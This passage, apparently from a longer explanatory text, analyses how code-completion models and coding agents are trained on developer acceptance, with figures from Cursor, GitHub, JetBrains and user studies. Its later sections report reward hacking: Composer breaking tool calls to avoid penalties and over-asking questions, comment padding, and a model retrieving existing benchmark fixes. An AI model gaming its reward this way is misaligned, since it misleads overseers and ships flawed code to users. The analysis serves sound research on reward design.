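Mozannar and colleagues had much more data. They used two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 Microsoft employees who wrote Python and had consented to the study. The programmers accepted about a fifth of the 168,807 suggestions in the logs.

Their method has two stages. When the programmer pauses, a first model estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the session so far. If the chance is low enough, as it might be after 30 rejections in a row, the system skips the request without generating a suggestion. If the chance is high enough, the system generates a suggestion and shows it. For estimates in between, the language model generates a suggestion, and a second model takes it into account in deciding whether to show it. The engineers set the cut-offs to hide as many suggestions as possible while ensuring that programmers would have rejected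 at least a chosen share of the hidden ones, such as 95%.

A model predicts acceptance much better when its input includes the suggestion. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it ranks the accepted one higher about 78% of the time, compared with 63% when it has no information about the suggestions themselves.

On logs that the models had not trained on, one setting hid 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It also avoided generating 12.9% of suggestions. A more aggressive setting, which ignored the resources needed to generate suggestions, hid 52.9%, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

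Those percentages make hiding suggestions look safer than it is. At the rate in the test data, programmers would accept 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The aggressive setting hides 529 of the 1,000, including 46 (8.7%) that programmers would have accepted. They see the other 471 and accept 179. The acceptance rate rises from 22.5% to 38%, but programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they would have accepted. Mozannar and colleagues put the new rate at 45.6%, which they expect is an overestimate. Their formula subtracts only 4.6% of the 225 acceptances, about 10, when it should subtract 46.

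These results all come from replaying old logs. No programmer worked with the filter on, so the results don't show whether it would have made anyone more productive. The paper recommends a keyboard shortcut that lets programmers see a suggestion even when the filter would hide it.

Acceptance also depends on more than the code. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or reading documentation. Adding those labels raised a model's accuracy from 62% to 84%. An editor can't observe what a developer is thinking, but it can record her past behaviour. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), a study of company data, the two strongest predictors were the version of the code editor and the share of suggestions the developer had accepted in the past. A filter that relies on these predictors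 selects partly by developer, so it will tend to show fewer suggestions to developers who seldom accept them, including those who do so because they check carefully.

### Why the same prediction makes a poor reward

A filter can only show or hide what the language model wrote. Mozannar and colleagues warn against going further by generating several candidates and displaying the one with the highest predicted acceptance, because that candidate may simply be the shortest.

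Suppose the model has written a seven-line function, and each line has a 90% chance of being what Nadia wants, independently of the others. The chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, compared with 90% for the first line alone. If the candidates include both the whole function and its first line, a system that maximizes acceptance will choose the single line. It can then offer the remaining lines one at a time, which is the splitting that Ziegler and colleagues warned about.

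To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion alone. They applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with known solutions. For each problem, the candidate suggestions were the correct solution cut off after each token (a word or fragment of a word), up to the complete text. The best candidate would usually be the complete solution.

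When the model was given only the problem description, the suggestion lengths it ranked highest were spread almost evenly from very short to complete. When it was also given one to three lines of the solution, it tended to rank short fragments highest. The top-ranked suggestion was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 of the 164 problems, and for at least 40 it was the first token, which might be just `return`.

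Nobody in this experiment accepted or rejected the fragments, and the model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot had displayed. If most of those were short, that may partly explain the preference for short fragments. But the argument about probabilities doesn't depend on what Copilot displayed, so a reward for acceptance will tend to favour short suggestions unless another part of the reward favours length.

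### What happened when JetBrains tried it

JetBrains has tested its filter and trigger models on real users. Both combine many small decision trees and use records of the developer's activity, such as typing speed. The table gives the change in each measure relative to the group without the model. "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant.

| Model and language | Users in the two groups | Acceptance rate | Ratio of completed code | Cancel rate |
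|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 151 and 127 | +46.5% | −9.6% (n.s.) | −36.7% |
| Filter, Python | 111 and 94 | +32.9% | −14.0% (n.s.) | −15.5% (n.s.) |
| Filter, Kotlin | 95 and 62 | +47.6% | −13.9% (n.s.) | −35.0% (n.s.) |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 1,740 and 1,771 | +2.7% | −2.4% | −4.5% |

The filter raised acceptance by between a third and a half. The prediction model isn't responsible for all of that increase, because the filter tests also included some fixed rules, such as hiding code that won't compile. The estimated changes in the ratio of completed code are all negative. None is statistically significant, but with so few users, a test could easily miss a real loss of 10%. De Moor and colleagues say that the filter reduces the ratio. The trigger test had many more users and showed a small but significant loss, though it concerns a different model and both of its groups already had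 the filter.

A trial without random assignment can easily exaggerate a filter's effect. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports a before-and-after comparison with nine active developers. Acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2% after the introduction of a trigger model that used only editor activity and blocked 35% of requests. Even if developers would have rejected every blocked suggestion, filtering alone would have raised the rate only to 18.4/65, or 28%. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the developers' tasks or how closely they read the remaining suggestions.

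### Fewer interruptions, but no more acceptances

GitHub's figures for next edit suggestions show the same trade-off in a commercial product. These suggestions are harder to time than ordinary completions, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* notes that developers are more likely to dismiss them. GitHub compared each of its three model updates in 2025 with the version then in use. The last column is the new version's shown rate times its acceptance rate, with the old version set to 1.

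| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | 1.179 × 1.100 ≈ 1.30 |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00 |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | 0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.96 |

The April release showed more suggestions and developers accepted a larger share of them, so acceptances rose. In May, the acceptance rate rose by 23%, but the implied number of acceptances stayed the same. In November, the rate rose even more, but the implied number fell by about 4%.

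The multiplication assumes that the percentages are relative changes and that developers had the same number of occasions for a suggestion with the old and new versions. The second assumption may be wrong. JetBrains' trigger model blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because developers behaved differently and created more occasions. If the same happened at GitHub, the number of acceptances would be higher than the table implies.

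Fewer interruptions may well be worth losing a few accepted suggestions. Suppose developers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before the November release and ignored or rejected 70. On the same assumptions, they would now accept about 29 and ignore or reject about 47, so they would lose about one acceptance and avoid about 23 interruptions. GitHub made the May release less eager because developers had complained of too many suggestions, although others wanted more. It did this partly by retraining the model and partly by adjusting the thresholds, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

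An editor can avoid some interruptions without predicting anything. Microsoft's engineers kept the model fixed and stopped the editor from showing a suggestion again after the developer had ignored it, which cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22%.

### Missing data for the next filter

A filter changes the log that the vendor will use to train the next filter. Suppose developers accept only 5% of suggestions after a closing bracket, so the current filter hides all suggestions there. The vendor then releases a better language model, and developers would accept 30% of its suggestions in that position. The filter still hides them, so the log contains no evidence of the improvement.

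Engineers can't fix this by relabelling the log. If they count hidden suggestions as rejections, they train the new filter to copy the old one's decisions. If they leave hidden suggestions out, the new filter learns from an unusually favourable sample. With the aggressive setting from the Microsoft study, developers would accept 38% of the suggestions in the log, but only 22.5% of everything the language model wrote.

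JetBrains therefore has to switch its existing models off to collect unbiased training data. This makes the product much worse for the developers affected, so the company collects far less data for the filter than for the trigger model. The shortage may explain why, in offline tests for some languages, blocking more requests with the trigger model sometimes worked better than leaving the decision to the filter, even though the filter has more information. Cursor avoids a separate filter by training the language model itself when to suggest nothing, but this still provides no feedback on suggestions that developers never see.

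A vendor could limit the damage by leaving the filter on but showing a small random sample of the suggestions it rejects. If the filter rejects 10,000 suggestions, the editor might show 200 of them. If developers accept 60 of those, the vendor can estimate that they would have accepted about 3,000 of the 10,000, and infer that its filter is out of date. The drawback is that developers also see 140 suggestions they don't want.

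## Training a model on accepted and rejected code

A filter can hide a bad suggestion, but the language model will keep generating similar ones. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor instead trains Tab, the model behind its inline suggestions, on what developers accept and reject. Tab runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

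### A price for interrupting

The training has to teach the model what to suggest and when to suggest nothing. If the reward were 1 for an accepted suggestion and 0 for everything else, making a suggestion would never score lower than staying silent, so the model would learn to interrupt developers all the time. The reward therefore needs to include a penalty for interruptions.

Call the charge *t*. The model pays *t* whenever the editor shows a suggestion and earns 1 if the developer accepts it. An acceptance is therefore worth 1 − *t*, a rejection −*t*, and silence 0. If the developer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

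*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is greater than *t*, so a model that maximizes its reward shows a suggestion only in that case. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the rule with *t* = 0.25, which gives rewards of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion that Nadia would accept 40% of the time then has an expected reward of 0.15, and one she would accept 10% of the time has an expected reward of −0.15.

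One way to choose *t* is to use the break-even formula for filters. When Nadia needed 3 seconds to read a suggestion that could save her 15 seconds, the right value of *t* was 3/15, or 0.20.

The penalty makes *t* the minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion shown, so the average acceptance rate will be higher than *t*. Suppose three suggestions have acceptance chances of 10%, 30% and 80%. With *t* = 0.25, the model shows the last two, and the average is 55%. With *t* = 0.35, it shows only the last, and the average rises to 80% even though the code is no better.

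### From keypresses to a changed model

Nobody tells the model what *p* is. It has to learn from the rewards, and Cursor uses a method called a policy gradient. The formula is

∇*J*(θ) = average of [∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) × *R*(*s*, *a*)].

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and *J* for its average reward. The situation *s* is the developer's current code, and the action *a* is a particular suggestion or silence. π is the probability the model gives that action, *R* is the reward that followed, and ∇ means the rate of change as θ changes. Applying the formula means finding, for each action, the adjustment that would make it more probable, multiplying that adjustment by the reward, and averaging the results. This makes actions with positive rewards more probable and those with negative rewards less probable. Cursor can compute the probabilities from the model and read the rewards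 from its logs, so it doesn't need a theory of why developers accept code.

A model with a single adjustable number *z* shows how this works. Let it show a suggestion with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and start at *z* = 0, where that probability is 50%. At this point, ∇ log π is 0.5 for showing the suggestion and −0.5 for silence. Suppose that developers would accept the suggestion only 10% of the time. In 100 such situations, the model shows it 50 times, and developers accept it 5 times and reject it 45 times. Silence has a reward of 0 and drops out, so the average is

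(5 × 0.5 × 0.75 − 45 × 0.5 × 0.25) / 100 = −0.0375.

The negative result means lowering *z* would raise the reward. If training moves *z* by ten times this amount, to −0.375, the chance of showing the suggestion falls from 50% to about 41%. At an acceptance rate of 40%, the same calculation gives +0.0375, so the chance rises instead.

The formula averages over the current model's actions. After the update, the model shows the suggestion 41% of the time, but the log came from a model that showed it 50% of the time. One small update makes little difference, but after many updates the log no longer matches the current model's behavior, and the calculation may change the model in the wrong direction. Cursor therefore releases a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for each step to collect fresh on-policy data, meaning data produced by the model being trained. In September 2025, that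 took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time, though Cursor can't train on those from users in Privacy Mode.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Developers did see far fewer unwanted suggestions. If they had accepted 25 of every 100 before, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject or ignore about 54 instead of 75. That is a real benefit, but it comes mostly from withholding suggestions that developers would have rejected, as a good filter would. Cursor gives no figures for how much of the accepted code stayed in place or whether it worked.

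RLinf's outside attempt to reproduce the method, described in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), shows how much it depends on having users. The team modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report a rejection if the developer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several answers to the same request, but a developer normally sees one suggestion, so the team chose a method that learns from single outcomes.

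The RLinf team, however, didn't have enough users to train on, so it had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score the completions from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised the average score of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.5. Because DeepSeek-V3.1 provided the scores for both training and evaluation, the results don't show whether the small model became better at completing code or learned to produce what DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly.

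### Why the reward favours short suggestions

A filter that ranks suggestions by predicted acceptance tends to favor fragments, and rewarding a model for acceptance trains the same bias into it. Suppose each line the model writes has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, and Nadia accepts a suggestion only if every line is right.

| Lines in the suggestion | Chance that all are right | Expected reward with *t* = 0.25 | Expected accepted lines |
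|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.08 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 21% | −0.04 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 11% | −0.14 | 1.07 |

Suggesting five lines gives Nadia twice as much accepted code per suggestion as suggesting one, but the single line earns the model about seven times the reward. At seven lines or more, the model earns more by making no suggestion. The incentive to suggest single lines is even stronger if the editor offers another line after each acceptance. Offering up to five lines one at a time earns an average reward of 1.85, because the model can collect the reward repeatedly. Nadia accepts 2.7 lines on average, but she has to stop and read 3.4 suggestions.

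Cursor's production reward depends partly on a suggestion's size and the chance to show more suggestions elsewhere in the code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't publish the formula, so outsiders can't tell how well it corrects the bias.

GitHub ran into the problem too. According to its *The road to better completions* (October 2025), the original Copilot "was optimized for the highest acceptance rate possible". GitHub doesn't say whether that optimization took place in training, in the filter or in the choice of which model to ship. It does say that concentrating on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, and that developers' complaints led it to optimize for accepted and retained characters as well. Its new completion model increased those characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, and responded 35% faster. Some of the gain may come from the speed, because a faster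 suggestion is more likely to appear before the developer has typed the code.

Counting characters changes the outcome for the order lookup in favour of the safe code, but only because that code happens to be longer. At the earlier acceptance rates of 40% and 30%, the insecure two-line version averages 0.8 accepted lines per suggestion and the safe five-line version averages 1.5. If the insecure version had needed five lines and the safe one two, the same measure would have favoured the insecure one. Checking whether the code is still there after five minutes wouldn't help, since Nadia has no reason to delete code that seems to work.

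A reward for length can also encourage padding. Suppose developers accept a three-line completion half the time, which yields 1.5 accepted lines on average. Now suppose the model adds two lines of comments, which explain code to human readers but don't affect what it does. Even if the acceptance rate falls to 45%, the average rises to 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 lines.

GitHub had a similar problem when an early version of its reinforcement learning pushed the model toward longer completions with too many comments. GitHub describes this as reward hacking and responded by penalizing unnecessary comments. It doesn't identify which part of the reward caused the problem, so the example with accepted lines is only one possible mechanism. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) adds a separate reward term for length because extra lines of code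 can otherwise earn undeserved rewards.

### A language model as the grader

GitHub's 2025 reward for completions had three parts: quality (the code compiles and follows the project's style), relevance (it stays on task), and helpfulness (it saves manual work and uses modern programming interfaces). The keypress that accepts a completion doesn't show which of these qualities the completion has.

GitHub arrived at a similar approach for next edit suggestions, according to its November 2025 account of the feature. Its engineers first trained a model on internal pull requests. The model seldom changed unfinished code and often suggested nothing, because a pull request contains the finished change without the half-written lines and abandoned attempts that came before it. The engineers then recorded internal volunteers editing code and trained a model to imitate them. That worked better, but imitating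 good edits doesn't teach a model which edits to avoid.

GitHub used reinforcement learning, with a large language model grading each suggested edit against written criteria. The criteria cover whether the edit is correct and whether the developer can easily read it on the screen. Engineers regularly study the trained model's output and add criteria when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. In 2026, GitHub still trained its unified model with a language-model grader, which marked each output as a pass or a fail.

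A grader solves the on-policy problem because it can score whatever the latest version of the model writes, thousands of times an hour, before anyone releases that version to users. It can also score edits for which nobody knows the right answer. In principle it could catch hidden flaws too, since a grader told to look for database commands built from user input would have caught the flaw in the order lookup. However, security isn't among the three qualities GitHub lists for completions, and a grader can make its own mistakes. A model trained against it will learn to exploit those mistakes, just as a model trained on acceptance learns to exploit developers' blind spots.

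### Choosing which model to ship

GitHub still uses acceptance, but later, when it decides which models to release. The company trains dozens of candidate models a month. Engineers test them offline and in their own work, and the most promising go into A/B tests that track acceptance, how often developers hide suggestions, and speed. Over the summer of 2025, GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates for next edit suggestions, but none was good enough to replace the model it had shipped in May. The model it released in November was the first to meet that standard.

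This arrangement keeps acceptance out of the reward, but GitHub can still optimize for acceptance. For example, a vendor might have five candidate models that differ only in how often they write the insecure version of the order lookup.

| Share of insecure lookups | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 33% |
| 40% | 34% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 70% | 37% |

The vendor ships the last model because it has the highest acceptance rate. Its engineers build the next five candidates from that model, and these write the insecure version between 50% and 90% of the time. The vendor picks the one at 90%, which has the highest acceptance rate, 39%. In two rounds, the share of insecure lookups has risen from a typical 50% to 90%, although the engineers never used acceptance as a reward in training. Animal breeders change a breed in the same way, by choosing which animals reproduce.

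Selection is much slower than a policy gradient. Choosing one of thirty candidates provides no more information than five yes-or-no answers, while each step of Tab's training can draw on millions of responses. A vendor can also reject a candidate that does badly on other measures, as Microsoft does with its guardrails. But this catches a flaw only if the flaw affects those measures, and in this example the candidates might have identical speed, retention and hide rates.

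When many candidates are tested, one can also pass by luck. If thirty candidates were no better than the current model and each had a 2.5% chance of passing by accident, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.975³⁰, or 53%. Luck probably doesn't explain the November release's 26.5% higher acceptance rate, but it could easily explain an improvement of 1% or 2%.

### Training an agent on users' reactions

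A coding agent edits files and runs commands, rather than offering one suggestion that a developer accepts or rejects with a keypress. Companies usually train agents in simulated projects, where the agent earns a reward if the tests pass. Engineers can simulate a developer's computer quite faithfully, but the developer's behavior is much harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Cursor's attempt in March 2026 to train Composer, its own agent model, on real users instead.

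Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and computes an update to the model. It then runs the new checkpoint through its benchmarks and releases it if they show no serious regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data remains on-policy. Individual reactions are noisy, and the engineers need very large batches to see any progress.

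Jackson and colleagues don't give the full reward formula, but they say that part of it depends on the edits the model makes. A later article by Cursor engineers Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*, explains how the company judges agents in its A/B tests. One measure, Keep Rate, tracks retention as the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. A language model also reads what the user writes next. Moving on to another feature counts as a strong sign of success, while pasting in an error report counts as a failure.

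In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the real-time training produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit remains in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time to respond | −10.3% |

The effects on quality are small. If the percentages are relative and 20 of every 100 users had sent a dissatisfied message before, about 19.4 would do so now. Cursor reports neither the starting rates nor the statistical uncertainty, and users may complain less just because the agent answers faster. Both measures of quality did improve, and they cover more of a developer's experience than a Tab press does. But neither would have exposed the problem with the order lookup, because Nadia would have kept the edit and moved on to her next feature.

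### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no negative reward.

Simple numbers show why this paid. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the model succeeds with probability *q*, trying the task is worth

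*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

Breaking the call is worth 0, so the model scores higher on average by breaking it whenever *q* is below 50%. Suppose the model gets 50 easy tasks, on which it succeeds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it succeeds 30% of the time. If it tries everything, it completes 45 + 15 = 60 tasks. If it breaks its calls on the hard ones, it completes only 45, but the recorded success rate rises from 60% to 90% because the training data then contains only the easy tasks.

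This is the same incentive that makes Tab stay silent, with a threshold of 50%. Cursor deliberately built silence into Tab's reward as a useful choice, but its engineers accidentally gave Composer a way to abstain when they cleaned their data. They fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call then scores −1, so trying the task is better whenever there is any chance of success.

The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Because the reward depended partly on Composer's edits, the model could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the user a question instead of writing code. An agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor couldn't treat every question as a failure. But the reward didn't discourage asking too often, and Jackson and colleagues say the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the trend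 through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilized.

### What later models learn from users

Users have a less direct role in Cursor's later accounts of its training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of an existing model on text and code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. After the release of Composer 2.5 in May, Lee Robinson of Cursor explained the company's approach in a talk, which AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) sets out in writing. Cursor uses ratings, comments and users' behaviour in A/B tests to find where a model is weak, and its researchers then write harder tests and training tasks for those weaknesses. In one kind of task, the model is given a working application with a feature removed and is rewarded for making the failing tests pass again, so the reward depends on the tests rather than on users'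 feedback.

Robinson also explains that an agent's session can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single verdict at the end doesn't identify which step caused a bad result. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at particular steps. As The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) explains, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a reminder of the available tools and trains the model toward what it would have done with the reminder.

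Users' sessions can also serve as plain training text. Cursor says that Grok 4.5, which it trained with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. This kind of training can teach a model how sessions usually go, without rewarding the ones that went well.

Developers' reactions now also help decide which model answers a request. In July 2026, Cursor launched Router, which chooses a model for each task, and tested it on user satisfaction and keep rate. *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* (O'Keefe and Volkov) reports that one of Router's settings achieved higher satisfaction than Anthropic's Fable model at 68% lower cost. However, neither satisfaction nor keep rate would reveal whether the code had become less secure.

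Few other model developers have described a loop as fast as Cursor's. JetBrains trained its Mellum completion models partly with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. *Mellum* (2025) says the feedback came from real-world use. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, concludes that most model developers still extract feedback from old logs and use it in a later round of training. It describes users' reactions as especially valuable because they are responses to what the agent did.

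Most sessions end without a clear verdict. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a critic, a model that scores an agent's work. It learned to predict 24 features of behaviour that are visible in every session, along with human feedback in the few sessions that had any. On programming problems where the choice could affect the result, using the critic to choose among eight attempts gave a success rate 15.9 points higher than choosing at random. The critic could also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but the 15.9-point gain comes from a benchmark with tests and doesn't show what would happen if a model trained against the critic for months.

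### Are users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues admit that real-time training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every step from data collection to the reward formula can contain a loophole. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. Cheating on a benchmark just raises the score, whereas real users want to get something done and will object, in effect reporting each attempted hack as a bug.

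*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Cursor researcher Naman Jain, examined successful solutions by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real bugs that developers had already fixed. In 63% of those solutions, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. Scores fell sharply when Cursor hid the projects' history and restricted internet access. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks that it wouldn't use in production. Cursor also warned that using more synthetic tasks had made Composer 2.5 more prone to reward hacking, according to The Indian Express.

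The two Composer cases give the argument less support. A user probably notices when the agent sends a broken tool call, but her reaction didn't affect training because Cursor had thrown the example away. In the case of the clarifying questions, engineers spotted the problem in a chart of editing rates, and users' reactions hadn't been enough to reverse the trend before the engineers changed the formula. In both cases the model could exploit the reward even if users weren't fooled. Cursor is right that a model must improve by climbing a reward that "truly captures what users want", but the difficulty is in designing such a reward.

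The bug reports are also a biased sample, because engineers find and close the loopholes that annoy users or distort a chart. During training, the model can keep exploiting the ones nobody notices, which include hidden flaws in its code. A benchmark with a test for SQL injection would fail the order lookup every time, no matter how pleased Nadia was with it. Cursor runs each new Composer checkpoint through its benchmarks before any user sees it, but those benchmarks can stop a release only over the faults they test for.

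## Why developers accept flawed code

Developers usually decide within a few seconds whether to press Tab, so how much a model's code improves from training on acceptance depends on what they can notice in that time.

Suppose Nadia starts a function called `average_order` and the editor suggests one line:

`return sum(order.total for order in orders) / len(orders)`

An AI assistant might suggest a line of code that calculates a customer's average order value. The developer can see that the variable names match hers, that the line looks like an average calculation, and that it fits the style of the file. But it divides by zero and crashes when a customer has never ordered anything, and she would have to imagine an empty list to notice. The line may also be wrong because of code that isn't on her screen. If code in a different file leaves cancelled orders in the list, the average will include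 money that the shop has refunded.

### Recognizing the right shape

In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) studied how programmers make these quick decisions. They watched 20 people, 15 from academia and five from industry, use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes on tasks in Python, Rust, Haskell and Java. The participants talked through their work, and the researchers labelled the recordings and built a theory from the patterns.

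One study describes two modes of using Copilot. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to get there faster. Participants in this mode looked for the function names, variables and control structures, such as loops, that they expected. One compared each suggestion with a mental picture of the code and trusted it more the closer it came. Another immediately rejected a suggestion with a loop because they wanted a function that calls itself. Judging code this way can lead programmers to reject correct code that looks unfamiliar or accept flawed code that looks the way they expected.

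Barke and colleagues connect this behaviour to older research on Fortran and COBOL. Programmers who had seen a snippet briefly were better at answering questions about control flow (the order in which steps run) than about data flow (where values come from and where they go). The two lines in Nadia's order lookup have ordinary control flow, but they contain a data-flow flaw because text from a visitor ends up inside a database command.

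In exploration, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed and uses Copilot to find out. Participants spent more than twice as long interacting with Copilot in this mode (249 minutes in total, against 105). They read suggestions line by line, ran code and looked up documentation, but they knew less about what the right answer should look like. Some opened a panel of alternative suggestions and became more confident if several of them called the same function. This agreement is weak evidence, because the alternatives all come from one model and can share a mistake.

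Accepted code was also hard to debug. One participant accepted a suggestion that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant spent a long time adding code unrelated to the error and never finished the task.

### Accepting first and checking later

Developers who press Tab to accept a suggestion may not have decided yet whether the code is good. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 people at Microsoft to work on a programming task with Copilot for up to about 20 minutes. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their session and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, checking a suggestion or waiting for one.

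These programmers spent 22.4% of the average session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new functionality. But they often accepted a suggestion before fully checking it, planning to come back to it. The label for this, one of 12, was "deferring thought", and participants used it 61 times. They accepted about 350 suggestions in all, so if each label refers to a separate suggestion, they accepted roughly one in six before checking it properly.

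Programmers had good reasons to put off checking Copilot's suggestions. Copilot often suggested a piece of code one line at a time, and a line might call a function that Copilot had not yet suggested, so it made sense to accept several lines and then judge them together. The length of the suggestions doesn't seem to explain the habit. Those that programmers put off checking averaged 76 characters and the others 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

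Programmers later edited 53% of the accepted suggestions they had postponed checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. A reward based only on the keypress that accepts a suggestion gives both groups the same score. A log that ends at that keypress also doesn't record most of the checking. For postponed suggestions, programmers spent an average of 3 seconds checking before acceptance and 15 seconds in total, including the time afterwards.

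Mozannar and colleagues conclude that postponed checks inflate acceptance rates, and they recommend measuring how much accepted code remains after a period such as ten minutes. This measure would exclude many suggestions that programmers regret accepting, but it would still count flawed code if they also miss the flaw on the second look. One participant worried that such bugs could "go unnoticed".

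Beginners have more trouble judging a suggestion. In *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) observed 19 university students who were near the end of their first programming course and had not used Copilot before. Each had 30 minutes to write a C++ program that takes a Minesweeper board and counts the mines next to each empty square.

Thirteen of the 19 students accepted code and then deleted it unchanged at least once, which suggests that they hadn't read it carefully first. Some went from one wrong suggestion to the next, accepting, adapting and deleting code without getting closer to a solution. One accepted several suggestions, apparently believing that Copilot would also check the program for correctness. Others typed out a suggestion character by character instead of pressing Tab, so a count of Tab presses would miss code they had taken from the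 assistant.

These are small studies of people using Copilot in 2022, mostly on tasks set by the researchers. Ordinary work adds other reasons for accepting code, such as an employer's target for using the assistant. Acceptance rates for completions have changed little since then, from 27% in GitHub's survey to the 31% that de Moor and colleagues reported in 2026. Developers may inspect code differently now, but the similar rates give no sign that they have become much stricter.

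### Reviewing an agent's work

With a coding agent, one decision can cover hundreds of lines. In the Microsoft study, programmers who checked a suggestion before accepting it spent about 7 seconds on about 70 characters, including any later checking, or about 10 characters a second. At that pace, a developer would need about 20 minutes to check a 300-line change with 40 characters per line.

In METR's 2025 trial, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or only about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. This is a rough guide to how closely they read the code, because the figure includes repairs and the amount of generated code varied. Developers also don't need to read every line with equal care. They can skim a list of settings and concentrate on the code that handles payments.

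Developers who don't read every line have to rely on other evidence, such as the agent's tests. If Nadia approves a change because the tests pass, she is relying on the agent's judgment of what needs testing, and the agent didn't test the order lookup against an attack.

### When visible mistakes become hidden flaws

The following example, with invented numbers, shows what these habits can do to training. A model makes 100 suggestions, of which 60 are correct, 25 are visibly wrong and 15 contain hidden flaws. Developers accept half of the correct suggestions and 4% of the visibly wrong ones. They can't distinguish the hidden flaws from correct code, so they accept half of those too. The expected number of acceptances is

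60 × 0.50 + 25 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.50 = 30 + 1 + 7.5 = 38.5.

The acceptance rate is 38.5%. Of the accepted suggestions, 8.5 are flawed, which is 22%.

Training on acceptance now changes 20 of the visibly wrong suggestions. They might become correct code, or code that looks right but contains hidden flaws.

| Model | Correct | Visibly wrong | Hidden flaws | Acceptance rate | Flawed share of accepted code |
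|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 25 | 15 | 38.5% | 22% |
| 20 mistakes become hidden flaws | 60 | 5 | 35 | 47.7% | 37% |
| 20 mistakes become correct code | 80 | 5 | 15 | 47.7% | 16% |

If the mistakes become hidden flaws, the acceptance rate rises by 9 percentage points even though the model doesn't write any more correct code. Developers still accept 30 correct suggestions, but the number of flawed ones they accept more than doubles, from 8.5 to 17.7.

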